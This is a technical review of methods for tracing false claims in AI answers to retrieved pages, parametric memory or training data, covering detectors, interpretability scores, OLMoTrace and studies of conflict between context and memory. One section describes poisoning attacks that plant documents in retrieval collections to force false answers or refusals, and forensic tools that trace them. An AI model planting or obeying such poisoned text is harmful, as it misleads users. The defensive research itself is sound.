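A long answer may contain dozens of sentences, and a deployer may not know which ones to investigate. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tested a quick way to choose. A model reads the finished answer twice, once with the retrieved text and once without it, and computes the probability of each token both times. The score of a sentence is the average over its tokens of:

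log P(token with context) − log P(token without context)

A sentence that depends on the retrieved text should have a high score. A low score suggests that the sentence may be unsupported. Further runs, each with one of five context chunks removed, show which chunk the sentence depends on most.

RAGTruth is a set of answers in which people marked the unsupported passages. On this set, the two-reading score ranked a random unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a random supported one 72–75% of the time, depending on which of six models did the scoring, compared with 50% by chance. A 14-billion-parameter language model that judged each sentence directly reached 85%, but it needed about 47 times as much computation as the smallest scoring model. Three people also checked the chunk that the method picked out for each of 120 supported sentences. The chunk fully supported the sentence in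 58% of cases and at least partly supported it in 82.5%.

The method did worst on short factual answers, where the figure was 60%. If the model learned a fact in training, such as the date of a bridge, it gives that fact a high probability with or without the page, so an answer the page supports can still look suspicious. Bouke also notes that if several chunks repeat the evidence for a sentence, removing any one of them can lower the sentence's probability only slightly, as with pages A and B.

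None of the six scoring models had written the answers, so the scores measure how much the scoring model depends on the context. The model that made the false claim may have behaved differently. The method is useful for deciding which sentences to examine, but it cannot by itself show what caused the false claim.

### Replacing the disputed fact

Removing a page also shortens the context, moves the other pages and takes away everything else the page contained. Replacing only the disputed fact, for example changing 1931 to 1928, avoids these side effects. The deployer has to change every copy of the fact, because if it changed only page A, page B would still supply the old date.

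If the model still answers 1931 after the date in the pages is replaced, the result is hard to interpret. If the model also learned 1931 in training, the pages and its training agreed in the original run, and the replacement made them conflict. The test then measures which source the model follows when the two conflict, which may not be the source it used originally.

Fouilhé and colleagues studied what decides such conflicts by repeating a 2023 experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick. In that experiment, a prompt states something false, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asks for the capital. The original covered small models from two families. The new study covered 31 models from four families, with up to 32 billion parameters, and included facts about athletes, books, companies and languages. Larger models generally gave the memorised answer more often, though the pattern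 varied between families.

The wording of the question alone changed how often a model relied on its memory by up to 80 percentage points, according to the paper's abstract, and by up to 95 in the test across all 31 models. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital when the prompt used an ordinary question. When the prompt instead ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the model gave the memorised capital 95% of the time.

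The surrounding text also had a large effect. Repeating the false statement once made every Pythia model follow it in 85–97% of cases. Adding 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells raised the rate for one Pythia model from 29% to 93%, but lowered it by as much as 39 points in other families. So removing an irrelevant page could change the answer even if the model used none of its content. This is another reason to include a control removal and to keep the user's exact wording in every rerun.

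These prompts were much simpler than those of a deployed assistant. The researchers used raw text without the usual chat formatting, and when they had a model write an answer, they allowed only ten new tokens, which left reasoning models no room to reason. The effects may differ in size in current assistants, but because the results depended on wording, it is unsafe to say that a model generally relies on its context or on its memory.

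A second study from September 2026, *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues), found much less conflict. The researchers gave nine open models short sets of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and asked them to write the facts out as sentences. Some sets were true, and others contained swapped names, places or dates. Another model, Kimi K3, then rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully each text followed its input. The average was only 0.049 points lower for the false inputs than for the true ones.

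The choice of judge affected this result. DeepSeek V4 Pro put the difference at 0.177, over three times as large, but it agreed much less closely with human ratings. On a held-out sample, its weighted kappa with those ratings was 0.35, compared with 0.71 for Kimi K3.

The two studies probably differ because they gave the models different tasks. Fouilhé and colleagues asked questions that a model could answer from memory, while Kochelka and colleagues asked models to restate the input. Many of the Czech and Slovak facts were also obscure. When asked to sort the inputs into true, altered and invented, the best model was right only 54% of the time and the smallest ones were close to chance, so the models may often have had no memory that conflicted with the input. But missing knowledge cannot fully explain the difference, because the large models were almost equally faithful to inputs they had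 classified as false.

Individual failures can occur even when the average effect is small. One altered input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and Llama 4 Scout changed it back to the true year, 1620, despite an instruction to preserve all values exactly. Answering a question from retrieved pages falls between the two tasks, so neither study's results can be used to predict how an assistant handled one particular date. To find out, the deployer has to run the replacement test on the prompt in question.

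### Tracing a planted document

Someone may have deliberately put a false document into a search collection. A business with millions of documents can't test them by removing one at a time, and removing one may not change the answer if the culprit added several that say the same thing. Two methods from overlapping research teams address this. Both start from a question and the wrong answer a user reported, and need access to the whole collection, so they suit a company's own document store better than the open web.

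*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics. It retrieves the five texts most relevant to the question and asks a language model whether each one leads towards the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. It sets aside the texts that do and searches again until it has found five that do not. In the paper's tests on three collections, it classified 97.4–99.6% of the texts correctly. It flagged at most 2.7% of legitimate texts and missed at most 3.2% of planted ones.

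Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, later proposed RAGOrigin, which relies less on a language model's judgment. It ranks the collection by similarity to the question and divides it into groups of five texts. It then runs the question with one group at a time as the only context, starting with the most similar. It stops once half of the groups tested have failed to produce the wrong answer, which usually leaves a few dozen candidates at most.

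RAGOrigin then gives each candidate three scores. The first is the text's similarity to the question, as measured by the search system. The second is how well a small language model can predict the question from the text. The third is the probability that the same model assigns to the wrong answer when the text is its only context. RAGOrigin puts the scores on a common scale, averages them, and uses a clustering algorithm to split the candidates into two groups. It flags the group with the higher average.

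Testing each text alone avoids the problem with pages A and B, because no other planted text is present to produce the same false claim. In the experiments, each question had five planted texts and the assistant read five texts at a time, so removing only one would often have left the other four in place.

The researchers compared the two methods on nine types of attack, five designed to produce a specific false answer and four designed to make the assistant refuse to answer. The table gives the range of error rates on two of the five collections they used.

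| Aim of the attack | Method | Honest texts flagged | Planted texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | RAGForensics | 2–6% | 0–1% |
| False answer | RAGOrigin | 0–3% | 0% |
| Refusal to answer | RAGForensics | 0–4% | 54–87% |
| Refusal to answer | RAGOrigin | 0–3% | 0% |

RAGOrigin's advantage is therefore much smaller for false claims than the overall results suggest. RAGOrigin took about two seconds per case on a machine with eight graphics processors. The zeros are rounded and include a few misses, though the researchers report a miss rate below 1% on all five collections.

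These error rates apply to cases where the researchers knew that planted texts had caused the answer. In a real incident, the error might come from the model's parametric memory. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest removing the flagged texts and asking the question again. If the model gives the same wrong answer, they conclude that no attack caused it, though a planted text that the search missed would give the same result. RAGOrigin needs such a separate check because its clustering step always produces a higher-scoring group, even when nobody has planted anything.

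Neither method can identify intent. The tourism page with the wrong opening year also makes the model more likely to answer 1931, so either method might flag it as planted. To tell an honest mistake from a deliberate falsehood, the deployer would need other evidence, such as records of who added the document and when.

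## Reading the model's internal activity

A closed-book rerun can show that the model is able to recall 1931, but not whether it did so in the original answer. Several methods look for evidence of this in the numbers the model computes as it writes. They require access to the model's weights, and researchers have mostly tested them on open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which are probably much smaller than those behind today's leading assistants.

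### How text and memory reach the answer

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a *vector*, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*, and the model computes the probabilities for the next token from its final value.

Two kinds of component add to the sum. An *attention head* weights each earlier token and brings in information from the tokens with the highest weights. Some heads, called *copying heads*, tend to carry a token's content forward unchanged, which is how "1931" on a page can end up in the answer. A *feed-forward layer* works on one position at a time and holds many of the associations learned in training, such as which city is a country's capital.

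A date from the page should therefore come mainly through attention heads, and a date remembered from training mainly through feed-forward layers. This division is approximate because feed-forward layers also process the attention heads' output.

The *logit lens* applies the model's final step to the partial sum at an earlier layer, which gives the probabilities the model would produce if it stopped there. Fouilhé and colleagues used it on prompts that contradicted a model's memory and found that the preference for either the prompt or memory became readable mainly in the late layers.

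### ReDeEP's two scores

ReDeEP, the method that Sun and colleagues developed to detect answers that conflict with retrieved text, gives each answer two kinds of score.

The *external-context score* measures how closely the answer follows the retrieved text to which an attention head gave the most weight. For each token of the answer, ReDeEP takes the 10% of retrieved tokens that the head weighted most and averages their vectors from the model's last layer. The score is the cosine similarity between this average and the vector at the answer token, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

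The *parametric-knowledge score* measures how much a feed-forward layer changed the prediction. ReDeEP applies the logit lens just before and just after the layer, then computes the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the two sets of probabilities. The divergence is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 bit if they have no token in common. ReDeEP treats a large change as a sign that stored knowledge entered the answer.

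It averages both scores over the answer's tokens and combines them:

hallucination score = α × (sum of parametric-knowledge scores) − β × (sum of external-context scores)

The sums cover only the layers and heads whose scores tracked hallucination most closely. The positive weights α and β come from a regression. In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average context score on sound answers than on hallucinated ones. The later feed-forward layers had higher averages for their own scores on hallucinated answers.

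Sun and colleagues also tested whether these components affect the answer. They added noise to the copying heads and amplified the selected feed-forward layers. Both changes reduced the probability of sound answers more than the same interference did elsewhere in the network. Their analysis suggests that the heads usually found the right passage and that the model lost the information later.

Researchers usually measure such a detector by its *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen hallucinated answer higher than a randomly chosen sound one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Across three Llama models and two versions of the method, ReDeEP's AUC was 0.73–0.82 on RAGTruth and 0.67–0.84 on Dolly (AC), a smaller set of answers based on accurate documents.

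Much of the RAGTruth result seems to come from a shortcut. RAGTruth mixes question answering, news summaries and a data-to-text task, in which the model turns structured records into prose. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text answers, compared with 52% for questions and 46% for summaries. A rule that labels every data-to-text answer as hallucinated and all others as sound reaches an AUC of 0.71 without examining the answers. The researchers then measured the token-by-token version of ReDeEP within each task.

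| Model | All tasks | Questions | Summaries | Data-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

The "Questions" column shows the accuracy to expect when tracing a false answer to a question, which is only modestly better than chance. The method also transferred badly, with an AUC of 0.50 on Dolly for Llama-3-8B when its settings were tuned on RAGTruth.

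*LUMINA* (2025) raises the more basic problem that Sun and colleagues showed their scores correlate with hallucination but did not check that the scores measure use of the context or of stored knowledge. A feed-forward layer might change a prediction just to complete a word or fix the grammar. Dassen and colleagues also object that the context score mixes the documents with the instructions and the question, although Sun and colleagues' published formula counts only attention to the retrieved text.

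### Splitting a token's probability seven ways

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, argue that considering only the conflict between retrieved text and feed-forward layers leaves out too much. Their method divides the probability of each token in the answer among seven sources: the user's query, the retrieved text, the earlier part of the answer, the current token, the feed-forward layers, the initial vector, and the final normalisation, which rescales the finished sum.

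The calculation applies a version of the logit lens before and after each component and credits the component with the change. For example, if "1931" is a single token whose probability is 0.02 before a layer's attention heads, 0.35 after them and 0.40 after the feed-forward step, the heads are credited with 0.33 and the feed-forward step with 0.05. Each later step starts where the previous one ended, so the initial value plus all the changes equals the token's final probability exactly.

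TPA then divides the 0.33 among the heads, giving more to those that pushed the output most strongly toward "1931", and divides each head's share according to its attention weights. If there were only one head and 60% of its attention weight fell on the retrieved text, that text would get about 0.20.

This last step is less exact than the total suggests. When a head reads an earlier word of the answer, that word's vector may already contain information from the tourism page. TPA would credit the earlier word, even though the information came from the page.

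A large contribution from feed-forward layers is normal for a word like "the" but suspicious for a name, so TPA averages the seven shares separately for 18 parts of speech. It then trains a classifier to detect hallucinations from the resulting 126 numbers per answer. The classifier's AUC on RAGTruth was 0.79 for Llama-2-7B, 0.87 for Llama-2-13B, 0.82 for Llama-3-8B and 0.91 for Mistral-7B.

These figures pool the three RAGTruth tasks, so the shortcut Dubanowska and colleagues found may have inflated them too. The paper's comparison on Dolly is also unreliable, because it appears to list ReDeEP's correlation coefficients as AUCs. The better version of ReDeEP beat TPA on two of the three Llama models, going by the AUCs Sun and colleagues reported.

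The extra sources carried information that a two-way split would miss. Removing the final normalisation from the features lowered the classifier's F1 score, which combines missed hallucinations and false alarms, by 5.83% on Llama-3-8B. But the signals differed between models. When the normalisation step contributed heavily to numbers, that suggested a hallucination in Llama-2-7B but a sound answer in Llama-2-13B, so an investigator can't apply a rule learned on one model to another, even within the same family.

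The query and the earlier part of the answer may be the most useful additions for tracing. A two-way split has no category for a date the user supplied or a bridge's age that the assistant calculated from a date earlier in its answer. Lu and colleagues did not test TPA on cases like these, where the true origin is known.

### When the retrieved page is false

ReDeEP and TPA both assume that the retrieved text is accurate and relevant. This assumption suits their purpose, which is to catch a model departing from good evidence, but it fails when the evidence is wrong.

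If the tourism page wrongly gives 1931 and the model copies the date, the context score should be high and the parametric score low. ReDeEP would then rate the false answer as sound. If the model instead ignored the page and correctly recalled 1934, ReDeEP would be more likely to flag the true answer. TPA's classifier learned from similar labels, so it should tend to make the same mistakes.

An investigator should therefore use the separate scores rather than the overall verdict. High reliance on the retrieved text would suggest that the claim came from the page, and a large contribution from feed-forward layers would suggest that it came from parametric memory. Either result would only be a lead, since neither method has an established error rate for identifying sources.

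### Removing a sentence and watching the network

Ablation can provide a more reliable starting point. In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) remove one sentence of the context at a time while holding the answer fixed. At each token of the answer, they compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions with and without the sentence, then add up these values. The answer depended most on the sentence with the largest total.

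In one example, a model answered that a mosquito has two wings. The method picked out the sentence that mentions "a pair of wings", and the divergence was largest at the token "two". A deployer could examine the token "1931" in the same way, so that the rest of the answer doesn't dominate the score.

The researchers tested the method on Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and later on models with up to 80 billion. On a set of questions that require several facts, it picked the right sentence about 10.7% more often on average than the alternatives, which included ContextCite. The benchmark counts a sentence as right if it is marked as containing the answer, so the test measures support more directly than causal origin. The method needs one run per sentence, and the contexts in this set averaged 94 sentences. ContextCite with 32 runs takes less compute for longer contexts.

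Li and colleagues then used the logit lens to find which heads and feed-forward layers changed most when the top sentence was missing. Most of these heads were in the later layers. To check that these components mattered, they took 200 questions that Qwen2-7B had answered wrongly and weakened the top five components whenever those components pushed the prediction away from the answer. The share of answers that contradicted the truth even though it was in the context fell from 13.4% to 8.2%. Weakening five random components lowered it only to 12.7%.

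They also suggest an alarm for answers that used no retrieved text, which would mark an answer as "low-evidence" if no sentence scores above 0.02 bits. Copies of the same claim could set off this alarm by mistake, so the deployer should remove all the copies at once before concluding that the date came from memory.

### Training a classifier on known sources

The detectors above were trained on answers that people had marked as sound or hallucinated. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) instead created examples where they knew the source of the answer. They took names from Wikipedia passages and tested whether a model could produce each name without the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage so the model had to recall it; otherwise, they left the name in so the model had to read it.

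To tell the two cases apart, they then trained a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal vectors as input. On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the best probes reached an F1 score of 0.95–0.96, averaged over the two classes. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored 0.65–0.68, so differences in wording explain a small part of the result.

The probe may partly detect whether the answer is present in the context rather than whether the model used it. When the researchers put the correct answer into an unrelated passage, their simpler probe's score fell to 0.72 and a more complex probe's score fell to 0.54. When the model could have read or recalled the answer, the probe attributed 87% of answers to the context. Brink and colleagues interpret this as a real preference for the context, but nobody knows the true source of those answers.

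The probe also scored lower, at 0.77–0.81, when the prompt directly contradicted the model's memory. Its only two labels are context and memory, so it would assign an invented date to one of them. Each new model needs its own probe, and a developer may have to rebuild the examples whenever training changes the facts stored in the model.

Even an accurate probe would not establish what caused the model's answer. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points out that a signal can predict which source a model follows, and editing the signal can change the answer, even if the unedited model does not use that signal to choose.

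### When reading and recalling produce the same words

A page that the assistant retrieves may also have been in its training data, so the model could write the same sentence whether it read a date on the page or recalled it from training. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) named this problem in *The Attribution Blind Spot* and proposed a method called Computational Reality Monitoring. The method's name comes from psychology, where "reality monitoring" refers to how people distinguish what they perceived from what they imagined.

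The method runs a prompt with and without the retrieved passage and measures how far the model's internal state moves:

shift at layer ℓ = (**h**with − **h**without) · **v**

Here **h** is the vector in the residual stream at the last token, and **v** is a direction chosen for that layer. By default, **v** is the direction along which the differences vary most in a sample of 100 passages. The dot product reduces each difference to one number, giving 10 to 23 numbers per passage, depending on the model. A classifier uses these numbers, along with a few measures of how the output changed, to predict whether the passage was in the training data.

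Yu and colleagues tested nine versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 250 Wikipedia passages each. The AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. Standard membership inference tests, which use only the probability a model gives to the passage, reached 0.55–0.60. The output measures added almost nothing, so nearly all the signal came from the internal state.

That comparison favors the method because the standard tests had no access to the model's internal state. A classifier that used the model's internal vector for the passage alone, without comparing two runs, had an average AUC of 0.76, against 0.84 for the new method, but the classifier did better on both Llama models. The paper also reports different AUCs for Llama-3.1-8B on what appears to be the same test: 0.78 in the main results and 0.96 in later tables.

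More seriously, some of the labels may be wrong. Yu and colleagues labelled passages from before March 2017 as seen in training and passages from after February 2018 as unseen, but the nine models came out in 2024, so they could have trained on many of the "unseen" passages. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) dates the later passages in the same collection, WikiMIA, to 2023 or after, which would reduce this problem.

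A simple classifier that used only the words in each passage, and no language model, identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's "seen" passages while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. On BookMIA, a similar collection of book extracts, word counts alone gave an AUC of 0.91, while Yu and colleagues' method gave AUCs of 0.84–0.97 on three models. Their method might therefore be detecting differences between older and newer text instead of what the model saw in training. When Yu and colleagues compared passages on similar topics, the AUC changed by no more than 0.06, but matching topics doesn't remove differences in date.

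On a third benchmark, MIMIR, the method performed near chance, with AUCs of 0.49–0.55 on three models. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the seen and unseen texts in their version coming from different collections, which they say hid the signal. This is strange, because texts from different collections are usually easier to tell apart. The result would also make sense if the method works mainly where old and new texts differ.

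Even if the signal is real, it does not establish the source of any single answer, as Yu and colleagues state. A model can read an answer from a page it also saw in training, and an unfamiliar page can prompt it to recall something similar from training. A high score for the tourism page would suggest that the model saw the page in training and could have recalled 1931, but it would not show whether the model did so in the answer under investigation.

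### Asking the model where the claim came from

A user can ask the assistant whether it took the date from a page or already knew it. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) examined how models produce answers to such questions. They gave four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters a one-sentence document and a factual question. After each answer, they asked the model whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge.

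As a model processes text, the software stores intermediate results for each token in a *key–value cache* to avoid recomputing them. The researchers edited this cache after the model had answered but before they asked about the source. Removing the document, or replacing it with another, never changed the model's report of its source in the main tests, even though the model could quote the replacement. They then took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the stored results for the question and answer from one run to the other. Every report switched to match the run that supplied the copied results.

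The reports therefore depend on a trace left while the model was answering, and aren't just guesses made afterward from the visible text. A model that answers "Paris" after reading that Paris is the capital of France reports the document as its source, even though it would have answered "Paris" without it. It's still unclear whether the trace records that the document contained the answer, that the model used the document, or both.

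The experiments also can't show how often such reports are right, because before editing anything, Afendulev and colleagues kept only the runs in which the answer and the report matched what they expected for that type of document. If an investigator asks for a report, the original documents should still be in the context. If the software has dropped them and processes the conversation again, it will compute a new trace without them, and the report may change.

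## Searching the training data for the claim

An investigator who concludes that the model recalled 1931 from its weights still doesn't know which training text contained the date. If the developer has released the training data, anyone can search it for the claim. The best-known tool for this is OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes the full training data of its Olmo models.

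### How OLMoTrace works

OLMoTrace finds the parts of a finished answer that appear word for word in the training data, along with documents that contain them. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMOTRACE*, report that for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct it searches 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, covering every stage of training. In a test on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens, it took an average of 4.46 seconds to find the matches and fetch the documents, without graphics processors.

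Scanning that much text for every answer would take far too long, so OLMoTrace uses infini-gram, a search engine based on a *suffix array*. A suffix is everything from one position in a text to its end, so a text of 4.6 trillion tokens has 4.6 trillion suffixes. The suffix array lists their starting positions in dictionary order, so all the suffixes that begin with "bridge opened in 1931" sit together in one block, and the block's length is the number of times the phrase occurs. The software finds the block by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeating the process on the remaining half. This takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion entries.

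OLMoTrace uses this index to find *maximal matching spans*, the longest stretches of the answer that occur in the training data. For each token in the answer, it looks up the text from that token to the end. The training data almost never contains that whole string, but the search ends where the string would fall in the sorted list, and one of the two neighboring entries shares the longest possible opening with it. If the answer reads "bridge opened in 1931 and replaced a ferry" and the neighbor reads "bridge opened in 1931 after two delays", the match is "bridge opened in 1931". OLMoTrace then drops any match that lies inside a longer one. A span can't run past the end of a sentence or line, or cut a word in half.

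Many of these spans are commonplace phrases, so the next step keeps only the most unusual. OLMoTrace multiplies together the frequencies of a span's tokens in the training data:

p(span) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token n)

Long spans and spans with rare words get the lowest scores. OLMoTrace keeps the lowest-scoring spans, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, or 23 spans for a 458-token answer. For each span it fetches up to ten documents, choosing at random if more than ten match. It then merges overlapping spans and repeated documents.

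Because of this filter, a claim can appear in the training data without being highlighted. A short phrase such as "in 1931" could easily be filtered out. HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace* describes text without a match as a potential hallucination, but an investigator should first search the full index for the claim.

Finally, OLMoTrace ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula for scoring how well a document matches a query. The query here is the user's prompt joined to the whole answer. The score is a sum over the words *q* in the query:

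score = Σ IDF(*q*) × *f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *b* × length / average length))

Here *f* is the number of times the word appears in the document. IDF, the *inverse document frequency*, is larger for words that fewer documents contain, so "ferry" counts for more than "the". The constant *k* limits the effect of repetition. If *k* is 1.5, a common setting, and the document is of average length, five occurrences of a word count 1.92 times as much as one, and no number of occurrences can count more than 2.5 times as much. The constant *b*, often 0.75, lowers the scores of long documents, which contain more of the query's words by chance.

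BM25 ranks documents by shared vocabulary, so a high-ranked document may match the topic without containing the false claim. An expert rated the results' relevance from 0 to 3, averaging 1.90 for the first document and 1.43 for the top five. Liu and colleagues then adjusted the settings with GPT-4o as the judge. Its average ratings rose from 1.73 to 1.82 for the first document and from 1.28 to 1.50 for the top five, so even the top result was often only partly relevant.

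### A false knowledge cutoff

Ai2 has used OLMoTrace to trace a false claim by its own model OLMo 2 13B. The model gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023, but Ai2's documentation for the base model gives December 2023. According to HKUST Library, Ai2 traced the wrong date to the post-training data. The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* also reports that the error came from examples used in fine-tuning, a part of post-training.

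Post-training text makes up only about 0.035% of the 32B model's training data, or 1.6 billion tokens. But it probably contains most of the examples of an assistant answering questions about itself, so a few bad examples could have a large effect.

*OLMo 2 32B* (2025), Ai2's announcement of the larger model, describes a matching correction. Ai2 removed instructions and preferred responses that mentioned a date cutoff "from the synthetic data generation process". Other models had presumably written these examples and included their own cutoff dates. Jiacheng Liu, who led the work on OLMoTrace, told VentureBeat the tool had revealed that some of OLMo 2's post-training data "was not good".

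This explanation is convincing because the claim was specific, the matching text was in a plausible place, and it is easy to see how the wrong date could have got there. However, it still lacks an ablation. The announcement does not report whether the false date disappeared, and the 32B model differed from the 13B model in size and in other parts of its training, so comparing the two would not isolate the effect of removing the examples. A better test would repeat the 13B model's post-training without those examples. This would be feasible for Ai2 because building the base model takes over 90% of the total training budget.

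Correcting the model's stated cutoff date would not establish what it knows. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes research by Jeffrey Cheng, Marc Marone and others, who found that a model's claimed cutoff often doesn't match its actual knowledge.

### Matches that occur by chance

A document can share a phrase with an answer but be otherwise unrelated to it. The programmer Simon Willison asked Olmo 3 to write a conference biography of him, and the model wrongly described him as a co-founder of co:here who works at Anthropic. *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (Willison, 2025) reports that none of the documents OLMoTrace highlighted was about him. One of the matching phrases, "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", came from a description of somebody else.

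Neither match Willison shows includes the false claims, so they don't show where those claims came from. An investigator would need to search the index for Willison's name near "co:here" and near "Anthropic". The AI Economy's *Meet OLMoTrace* reports a similar case, in which a question about Microsoft's 50th anniversary brought up a document involving the Soviet Union.

Even a match in a document on the right subject may be incidental. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the model solves a competition problem and calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 items from 10. The same calculation appears word for word in the post-training data. The Decoder takes this as evidence that the model had memorised a solution, but a model that can do the arithmetic could write the same line without having seen it.

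Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the answer, or even as support for it. In The AI Economy, Liu calls the results "associations", but Ai2's chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, describes them as showing "the source of that model's response". The paper's warning is more accurate, because OLMoTrace doesn't test what the model would have written if a document had not been in its training data.

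Finding a nonsense phrase such as "vegetative electron microscopy" in the training data is strong evidence that the model got it there, because the phrase is unlikely to arise independently. A match for "The bridge opened in 1931" is weaker evidence, since a model could easily produce that sentence by combining a common phrase with a plausible year.

### How closely models follow their data

Suppose the search does find an article that gives 1931 for the right bridge. Whether the article could explain the answer depends on how closely a model's predictions follow the text it was trained on. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, measured this by counting how often each token follows a given string in the training data:

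P(token | string) = count(string followed by token) / count(string)

These proportions make up the *empirical next-token distribution*. If "the bridge opened in" were followed by 1931 seven times and by 1934 three times, the distribution would be 0.7 for 1931 and 0.3 for 1934. A model with unlimited flexibility would minimize its pretraining error by reproducing these proportions exactly.

Izzo compared them with the predictions of Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on a sample of about 84,000 strings from the training data. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give each token. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. For 20% of the sample, the distance was at most 0.0056, which is almost a perfect match. The remaining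 80% varied widely, with some distances close to 1.

The 20% figure doesn't apply to ordinary text. Nearly all the strings in a random sample would have occurred only once, so Izzo aimed for equal numbers from each band of length and frequency.

The closest matches were mostly templates, code and other boilerplate. For the 12-billion-parameter model, strings in the best-matching tenth of the sample occurred a median of about 22,000 times, compared with 2 for the worst-matching tenth. If a string occurs only once, the counts give a probability of 1 to whatever followed it, but the model often spreads its probability over many continuations. The model's predictions also differed from the counts for some strings with over 10,000 occurrences, especially short ones that many different tokens can follow.

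A single article that gives 1931 is therefore weak evidence that the model's answer came from that article. The model could have learned the date there, but a sentence that appeared only once may have had little effect on it. If the same sentence appeared 22,000 times, the training data would explain the answer much better, but no single copy would be responsible, for the same reason as with retrieved pages A and B.

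Chance in training also affects a model's predictions. Izzo compared models of the same size trained on the same text, but in a different order and from different random starting weights. Their predictions differed, although for the larger models the average difference was smaller than the gap between the models' predictions and the counts.

The study covers only exact strings, one token at a time, in base models. It can't rule out that a model learned a fact from one article with the help of other documents that worded it differently. Izzo also notes that Pythia's developers set the starting weights of the two largest models incorrectly, which may have affected how well those models trained.

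### When the search finds nothing

A claim can have a source in the training data even if a search for its exact words finds nothing. For example, a search for "opened in 1931" would miss a local history site with the words "the first cars crossed in 1931". The source could also use another name for the bridge or be in another language.

Paraphrases can be important sources of a false claim. Ai2 describes an experiment in which researchers added new facts to the training data of Olmo models about every 100 steps and tracked the models' confidence in them. The models memorised exact repeats quickly but forgot them faster than paraphrased facts. A falsehood that many sites have reworded could therefore persist in a model even if no single wording appears often.

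Many ordinary phrases are also missing from training data. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, indexed the 1.3 trillion tokens of RedPajama, an open training set, and searched it for every short run of tokens from three sets of test questions. The table gives the share of these runs that never occurred in RedPajama.

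| Question set | Runs of 3 tokens | Runs of 4 tokens | Runs of 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 3.3% | 15.0% | 32.0% |
| NQ-Open (general knowledge) | 4.8% | 21.1% | 44.4% |
| CoQA (conversations about a passage) | 1.6% | 9.4% | 24.8% |

These runs are often shorter than they sound, since a single word such as "Manifesto" can take three tokens. One of the missing phrases was the fairly ordinary "asked king to send him". The researchers left books out of the index for copyright reasons, and some of the missing phrases may occur there. Even so, a model clearly has to handle many word sequences it never saw in training, so the absence of a sentence is poor evidence that the model made up the fact in it.

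Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the counts predict errors, using two RedPajama models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. On the two question sets that the models had to answer without a passage, the frequency of the question's phrases distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only about 0.6. The model's probability for its own answer distinguished them better. Very frequent answers were often wrong, because many were stock phrases.

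Combining the counts with the model's probabilities helped a little. A small decision tree's accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1% on TriviaQA and from 71.2% to 72.8% on CoQA, where guessing would score 50%. On NQ-Open it rose from 58.8% to 72.7%, but a simple threshold on the model's probability reached 64.2%, and the results varied a lot between runs. Some of the errors that the counts helped to catch were not false claims. In the paper's examples, the model had written "Q:" instead of an answer.

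### Checking whether two names appear together

An investigator can avoid some problems with wording by searching for names instead of sentences. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to decide when an assistant should search for documents. A small language model reduces each sentence of the answer to a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the bridge", "opened in" and "1931". Infini-gram then counts the passages of up to 1,000 tokens that contain both the subject and the object. If there are none, the system retrieves documents and rewrites the sentence.

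In one example, a model had to name the mother of Xawery Żuławski, the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. It answered "Anna Żuławski", a name that never appeared near the director's in the training data. The system therefore searched for his mother and found the correct name, Małgorzata Braunek.

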